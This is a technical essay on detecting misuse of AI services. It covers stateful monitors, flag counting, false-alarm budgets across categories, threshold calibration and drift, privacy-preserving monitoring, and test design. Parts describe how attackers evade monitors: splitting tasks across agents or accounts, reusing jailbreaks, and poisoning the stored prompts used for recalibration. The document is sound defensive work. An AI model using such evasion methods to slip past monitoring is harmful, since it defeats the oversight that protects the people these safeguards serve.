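A gate that scores exchanges one at a time doesn't combine evidence across them. Suppose a certain kind of request is three times as common in attacks as in ordinary work, a likelihood ratio of 3. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, one such request raises the probability of an attack to only about 0.03%, too low for any sensible gate to flag. Ten such requests from the same account, if each is independent evidence, have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the probability to about 86%. But if the gate clears all ten and the system keeps no record of their scores, the requests never reach a category-specific classifier.

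### Counting flags before acting

The simplest way to use history is to count an account's flags and act only when they reach some number, such as three. Take a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a benign account with 1,000 exchanges. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The chance of three or more flags is about 1.4%. If an attacker's account has 50 harmful exchanges and the classifier has a 30% chance of catching each one, the account will collect 15 flags on average, and the chance that it collects fewer than three is about 1 in 220,000. A classifier that misses most harmful exchanges could therefore still catch nearly every account like this one.

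As with two stages, the result depends on errors being independent. In practice, false alarms cluster in the accounts of people who work on sensitive subjects. Suppose 200 of 10,000 benign accounts belong to biologists and security staff, and the classifier flags 1% of their exchanges and about 0.03% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 0.05%.

| Benign accounts | At least one false alarm | Three or more |
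|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, if alarms are independent | about 3,900 | about 140 |
| 200 biologists and security staff | 200 | about 199 |
| 9,800 other users | about 2,600 | about 37 |

Clustering raises the number of accounts with three or more false alarms from about 140 to about 240, and more than 80% of those accounts belong to 2% of the users. The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is not pessimistic, since the Google and Reflection AI probes flagged around 6% of benign security questions.

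Raising the threshold to 20 flags would wrongly catch only about one in 300 of the biologists and security staff, but it would also catch only about 8% of the attackers with 50 harmful exchanges. The developer would do better to compare each account with others that do similar work, if it can reliably tell what that work is.

Misses can cluster too. A recall of 30% might mean that the classifier flags nearly every request in three campaigns out of ten and none in the other seven. Counting flags would then catch only those three campaigns, however long the others went on. The dating apps are similar to the seven missed campaigns. If no single exchange looks harmful, there are no flags to count, and something has to examine the exchanges together.

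### A test with published error rates

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that does this. They simulated attackers who split a hacking task among AI agents in separate accounts, and mixed the attacks into ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic.

A language model first scores how suspicious each new request is, given the conversation so far. The system then groups the conversation with similar ones from all users. It escalates the request if the score is high or if the group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious conversations from other sessions. At the second stage, the same model reads the request together with the most suspicious related conversations. The system is still a cascade, but its gate also uses past traffic.

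In the results below, an attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With history | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With history | 65.8% | 1.47% |
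| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With history | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At equal recall (the last two rows), the monitor with history raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The second stage ran so rarely that almost 99% of requests had negligible extra delay.

The false-positive rates are still far too high for a large service. If each exchange on the imaginary service were a separate conversation, a rate of 1.47% would mean about 147,000 false alarms a day. In the test, at least one conversation in 100 was an attack, compared with one exchange in 100,000 on the imaginary service. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of using history narrowed as benign traffic grew.

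It is also unclear how much of the gain came from history, because the new monitor added a second stage at the same time. The second stage might have helped even without related conversations, which could be tested by giving it only the current one. There is some evidence that history mattered. When testers attacked the monitor, it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within the same conversation also helped at first, but the effect levelled off after a few thousand tokens.

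Those tests, in which six people attacked successive versions over two months, also showed that memory can cause false alarms. In an earlier version, ambiguous examples stayed in the record too long and raised the false-positive rate. Brown and colleagues then removed duplicates and showed the second stage only the most suspicious examples. Memory also unexpectedly helped catch ordinary jailbreaks that attackers had reused, with small changes, across accounts.

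### Keeping the data with the customer

A system can examine past exchanges only if someone has stored them. Many business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts and responses. For Fable 5, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of retention. Many of them, especially those in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the model on those terms, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

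Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reported that Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Customers can keep their prompts and responses in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for stolen credentials, AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

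When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the stored conversations. The customer's own security team looks up the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

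The security team acts as a human verifier that can use information from outside the conversation. A bank's team, for example, can find out whether the person probing the bank's servers is an employee with permission to do so.

This arrangement works much less well if the customer is misusing the model. In one case from the threat report, a platform covertly gave access to Anthropic's models to virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. A safety system that relies on the customer's own reviewers therefore also depends on careful vetting of customers.

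OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity, but not the conversation, and can use these to decide on enforcement. The customer can appeal and choose to share more. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders couldn't check the privacy claim.

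Neither company's announcement included error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms these systems raise. Anthropic's system also adds monitoring to the checks on individual requests. This may catch more misuse, but a student whose question the existing classifiers blocked still won't get an answer.

Counting flags requires much less data than reading old conversations. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention, so in principle it could count an account's flags without storing any text. But without the text, a reviewer couldn't check whether the flags were right.

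### Reviewing summaries

Reading everything an account has done takes a lot of compute. A thousand exchanges of 1,500 words each come to 1.5 million words. A developer could have one model summarise each exchange in about 50 words and another review the resulting 50,000 words. The second model might detect that an account had collected the names of a company's staff, copied its login page and then written an urgent email about passwords, even if each summary looked harmless on its own.

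Summaries also let the developer delete the original text sooner, although a summary of someone's medical question may be as private as the question. The main weakness is that the first model has to drop details before the pattern is known. For the dating apps, it might accurately write "romantic role-play" thousands of times. The reviewer would learn that the operation was large, but not that its users thought they were talking to people.

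Anthropic summarised the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour that the analysis had revealed. The study covered only banned accounts, so it did not measure false alarms.

There appear to be no published error rates for reviewing accounts this way. Meta's detector for misleading ads also judged summaries, but only one ad at a time, so it could not look for patterns across many exchanges.

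### Late detection, and accounts that don't match people

Waiting for a pattern means answering some harmful requests first. If the classifier catches 30% of an attacker's requests, the third flag comes after ten requests on average, and seven of those ten go through unflagged. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one, but its slowest detections still came after about 25 harmful steps.

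Human investigation takes longer. After Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations in 2025, it spent ten days mapping the full operation, banning accounts as it identified them. That delay may be acceptable for a phishing campaign that runs for months, but not when a single answer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Reviewing an account's history therefore can't replace a classifier that blocks individual exchanges.

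In the web-attack logs, an address's history helped much more than a second stage, but each address carried only one kind of traffic. An account with an AI developer can mix harmless and harmful requests, and an attacker can use many accounts. If an attacker spreads 50 harmful requests evenly over ten accounts, each account has only a 16% chance of reaching three flags. The threat report describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and operators affiliated with Alibaba who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning.

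A developer can try to connect such accounts through identity checks and account metadata, which means collecting more personal information. Brown and colleagues instead connect conversations by their content, regardless of account. This method is harder to evade by opening new accounts, but it also groups a security professional's work with an attacker's, so one person's suspicious requests can count against another.

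Sometimes several people share one account. Anthropic found a reseller that used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. A politically motivated hacker used stolen access keys and mixed the attack traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. In that case, counting flags by account would combine the hacker's flags with the owner's, and a ban would cut off the owner too.

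## How should alarm thresholds be set and tested across dozens of categories?

A developer should decide how many false alarms to accept across the whole service, then divide that number among the categories in the way that prevents the most harm. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but testing the resulting thresholds is much harder because a rare category may have only 20 known attacks.

### Dividing the budget

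Suppose the imaginary service accepts false alarms on 0.05% of benign exchanges, or about 5,000 a day. An equal split gives each of 40 specialists 0.00125%, or 125 false alarms a day. (If specialists sometimes flag the same exchange, the total will be below 5,000 and the developer can loosen some thresholds.)

Splitting the allowed false alarms equally would be best if every category did the same amount of harm and every specialist were equally good. Otherwise, the developer can usually prevent more harm with the same total by moving false alarms from one category to another. Suppose allowing one more false alarm a day for poisons would prevent more harm than allowing one more for spam. The developer should then lower the poison threshold enough to add one false alarm a day and raise the spam threshold enough to remove one. The developer should keep making such trades until allowing one more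 false alarm would prevent the same amount of harm in every category.

In symbols, let category i have nᵢ attacks a day, each doing harm wᵢ, and let rᵢ(aᵢ) be the specialist's recall when it raises aᵢ false alarms a day. The developer wants the largest total of wᵢnᵢrᵢ(aᵢ) for a fixed total of aᵢ. At the best split, this quantity is equal across categories:

wᵢ × nᵢ × (extra recall from one more false alarm)

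A category gets no budget at all if even its first false alarm would prevent less harm than the last one elsewhere.

*Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (Mosalli, Blouin and Aghdam, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for underwater sensors guarding a strait. The sensors share a false-alarm budget because a watch officer can handle only so many alarms an hour. In a simulated deep-water passage, using the rule instead of an equal split improved the paper's measure of detection on the intruder's best route by 14.9%, with the same number of sensors and alarms.

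Their intruder chooses the weakest route, and some attackers on an AI service can do something similar. If the developer tightens the threshold for spam, a fraudster may start to describe phishing emails as marketing. The developer then has to re-estimate the number of attacks in each category.

### A severe category and a common one

Take two of the 40 categories, with 250 false alarms a day between them. The first has two attacks a day, each doing 1,000 units of harm. The second has 80 attacks a day, each doing one unit. Suppose both specialists have this recall when they raise a false alarms a day:

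recall = a / (a + 25)

Each therefore catches half of its attacks at 25 false alarms a day, and allowing more false alarms brings smaller and smaller gains in attacks caught. All these numbers are invented.

| False alarms a day, severe / mild | Recall, severe | Recall, mild | Harm prevented a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 / 125 | 83% | 83% | 1,733 |
| 225 / 25 | 90% | 50% | 1,840 |
| 250 / 0 | 91% | 0% | 1,818 |

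With the equal split, allowing one more false alarm prevents about 2.2 units of harm in the severe category and 0.09 in the mild one. With 225 false alarms allowed in the severe category and 25 in the mild one, allowing one more prevents 0.8 units in either, so shifting false alarms between them can't reduce harm further. This split prevents more harm than the equal one but catches only about 42 attacks a day instead of 68. A developer that reported a single recall figure for all attacks would therefore appear to have made the system worse.

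Severe categories don't always need a much larger share. If the specialist for the severe category could catch half of its attacks with only one false alarm a day, the best split would be 137 and 113, because it would already catch 99% of them.

The weight of 1,000 is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. In this example, cutting it to 250 moves only 36 false alarms from the severe category to the mild one, but the choice of weight can matter more elsewhere. Google's change of error weights more than tripled its probe's false positives.

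Some companies already rank harms in this way. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta orders its human review queues by a score based on a post's predicted severity, its predicted views and the time needed to review it.

A simpler method is to set a minimum recall for each level of severity. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 evaluators at the education company MagicSchool, each a language model that checks a chatbot's answers for one kind of failure. Evaluators for critical failures had to catch every severe test case, while the others could miss a few. Among the versions that passed, the team generally chose the one that raised the fewest flags. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The selection method can't explain all of this gain, because the team also changed the instructions and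 some of the models, and required several runs of a model to agree before raising a flag.

### Why one step at a time can fail

The trading rule assumes that each additional false alarm helps less than the one before, but real classifiers sometimes break this assumption. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals to find jailbreaks. One detector caught 11% of a family of attacks on Llama 2 at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A developer who allowed one more false alarm at a time might see almost no benefit and stop just before the jump. It is safer to plot each specialist's recall across all the false-positive rates the developer could accept, and to compare larger shifts of the false-alarm budget between specialists as well as small ones.

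Tuning each category separately can also greatly reduce recall. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, combined nine classifiers for Korean hate speech and flagged a comment if any of them did. At a precision of 95% or more, tuning the nine thresholds together gave 85% recall, while tuning them separately gave 49%. Using the same threshold for all nine did not reach that precision. A single model trained for the whole policy did slightly better, with 87% recall.

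### Tuning the gate with the specialists

A developer should set each specialist's threshold on the traffic that the gate escalates. If the gate escalates 500,000 benign exchanges a day, a specialist allowed 125 false alarms a day can flag 0.025% of them. If the developer instead sets the threshold to flag 0.00125% of ordinary traffic, and the specialist's errors are independent of the gate's, the specialist will raise only about six false alarms a day and miss attacks that a looser threshold could catch. Anthropic used this simpler method in an earlier cascade, calibrating the second stage as if it worked alone.

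The gate's threshold affects how the specialists' thresholds should be set. In the earlier example, the gate escalates 95% of attacks and the specialist catches 90% of those, for an overall recall of 85.5%. If a looser gate escalated 99% of attacks, the specialist could match that recall by catching only 86.4% of the attacks it receives. Its threshold could then be stricter, but it would also receive more benign exchanges, so only a test on real traffic can show which pair of thresholds raises fewer false alarms.

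To choose the gate threshold, a developer could run every specialist on a large sample of traffic and record all the scores. For each of perhaps ten thresholds, it would keep the exchanges that the gate would escalate and divide the false-alarm budget among the specialists again. It would then pick the threshold that prevents the most harm without using too much computing power. A shared gate makes this harder, because loosening it to catch more fraud also sends more benign exchanges to the poison specialist. The developer can avoid this if the gate produces a separate score for each category.

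*Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015) applies similar reasoning to reducing computation. Its method starts with thresholds that keep every positive training example. It then repeatedly adjusts the threshold at whichever stage gives the largest reduction in computation per unit of recall lost, until recall reaches the lowest acceptable level. A developer could use the same method to reduce false alarms instead of computation.

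Trying many threshold combinations is risky because the one that looks best on a small sample may only have been lucky. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, checked methods for tuning cascades with two thresholds, like Google's. One earlier method, LOTUS, came with a guarantee that it would meet its accuracy targets 95% of the time. When the target was 95% accuracy, the guarantee failed on 38 of 42 benchmarks, and in one case accuracy fell more than 76 percentage points short. One cause, according to the paper, is that such methods test many thresholds without correcting for the number of attempts.

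Their own method met its targets on all 42. It also labels more of the examples likely to be informative, since a random sample of traffic with few positives is almost all obvious negatives. But its targets measure agreement with the second-stage model, so if that model wrongly flags the snake venom question, a cascade that also flags it counts as correct.

### What 20 attacks can show

Suppose a category-specific classifier catches all 20 attacks in its test set. A classifier with a true recall of 86% would do this about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% lower bound on recall is about 86%, and the classifier could still miss one attack in seven.

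With 40 categories, some of the bounds are likely to be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident that all 40 hold, the developer can allow each bound a 0.125% chance of error instead of 5%.

| Test attacks, all caught | Lower bound for one category | Lower bound if all 40 must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 72% |
| 59 | 95% | 89% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

MagicSchool's evaluators caught all 570 of their severe test cases, but some evaluators were tested on only 12 cases each. For those, Rohlfs and colleagues use a slightly stricter calculation and give a lower bound of 73.5% on the share of severe cases caught. The test cases were also synthetic and deliberately unambiguous, so real failures may be harder to catch.

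Common statistical shortcuts understate this uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results, but if all 20 results are successes, every new sample is all successes too, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In simulations with 15 test items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that a bootstrap interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 69% of the time. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, did so 96% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

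None of these formulas helps if the test attacks are near-copies, because 20 versions of one jailbreak provide much less evidence than 20 separate attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues used one set of hundreds of prompts built around the same harmful request, with different strings of characters added. They had to write 850 prompts with different requests to test whether the result held more generally.

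### Measuring very low false-positive rates

A false-positive rate of 0.00125% is one in 80,000. *Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three", by which the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/n if the event doesn't occur in n trials. Showing that a specialist's rate is below 0.00125% therefore takes about 240,000 benign exchanges with no false alarms.

Even a good specialist would usually fail that test. If its true false-alarm rate were half the limit, it would have a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 240,000 exchanges. If the test used two million exchanges, the developer could accept up to 16 false alarms, and the same specialist would pass about 87% of the time.

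The imaginary service handles two million exchanges in about five hours. Reviewers need to read only the flagged exchanges, because the test counts false alarms and nearly all the traffic is benign. On a large service, the false-positive rate of a rare category is therefore much easier to measure than its recall. But the exchanges must come from many accounts, because a thousand questions from one biologist are not independent trials.

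*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that a threshold that exactly meets the false-alarm limit on a sample can have a much higher true rate, and recommends a stricter threshold that keeps the true rate below the limit with high probability. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds this way for probes that monitor AI agents. One benchmark had only 23 independent benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

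### Thresholds go out of date

These guarantees hold only while the traffic resembles the sample. On another of Gao's benchmarks, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7–20.0% on new tasks. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, and it flagged 11.6–27.2% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on real prompts corrected the false alarm rate but lowered recall, sometimes to almost zero for particular kinds of attack.

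Updating the monitored model can have the same effect on a probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before, so a developer that checked only the ranking would have missed the increase.

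They could restore the rate without new labels by scoring a stored set of benign prompts and choosing the threshold again. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes running a similar routine for security classifiers at every release. But the stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. Restoring the false-positive rate doesn't guarantee the old recall, so the developer should also rerun the attack tests.

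### A fair test of staging

A developer could isolate the effect of the gate by running the same 40 specialists on the same traffic with and without it. A single-stage classifier built from the same base model and training data would be a useful third system to compare. If the developer trains the gated specialists on harmless exchanges that the gate has flagged, the other systems should be trained on those examples too. Otherwise the test would mix the effect of staging with the effect of better data.

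The developer would tune each system toward the same recall on one set of data, then compare false alarms on another. With 20 attacks per category, the developer can match recall only roughly. A category-specific classifier that catches 18 of 20 could have a true recall anywhere from 68% to 99%. Over all 800 attacks, a recall of 90% would be accurate to about two percentage points. The results could therefore be fairly firm for the whole system but only tentative for each category.

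The false-alarm budget and its unit should be fixed in advance. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, set its budget before any results were seen. It also notes that detectors which make fewer decisions raise fewer alarms at the same false-positive rate. On an AI service, a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange means that about 1% of benign 20-exchange conversations will have at least one false alarm, if errors are independent.

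In a month-long shadow deployment, all three systems would score the same live exchanges, and reviewers would check a sample of the flagged ones. This would measure false alarms at the rate at which misuse really occurs, but it can't show how attackers would adapt, so the developer would still need people to attack each system.

Test results should report false alarms separately for each category and for groups such as biologists, security staff and programmers. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack. Both percentages come from the same two false alarms, so a test also needs enough benign traffic from each group.

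Published evaluations include parts of this design. Cunningham and colleagues tested on a month of live traffic, but reported one flag rate for all users and no comparison without the gate. The earlier test by Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 conversations. Even with no false alarms, a sample that size could only have shown that the rate was below about 0.06%, which is 48 times the limit for one of 40 categories.

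A large developer could manage the review work. Checking 100 flags in each of 40 categories, at five minutes per flag, would take about 330 hours per system, or less where the systems flag the same exchanges.
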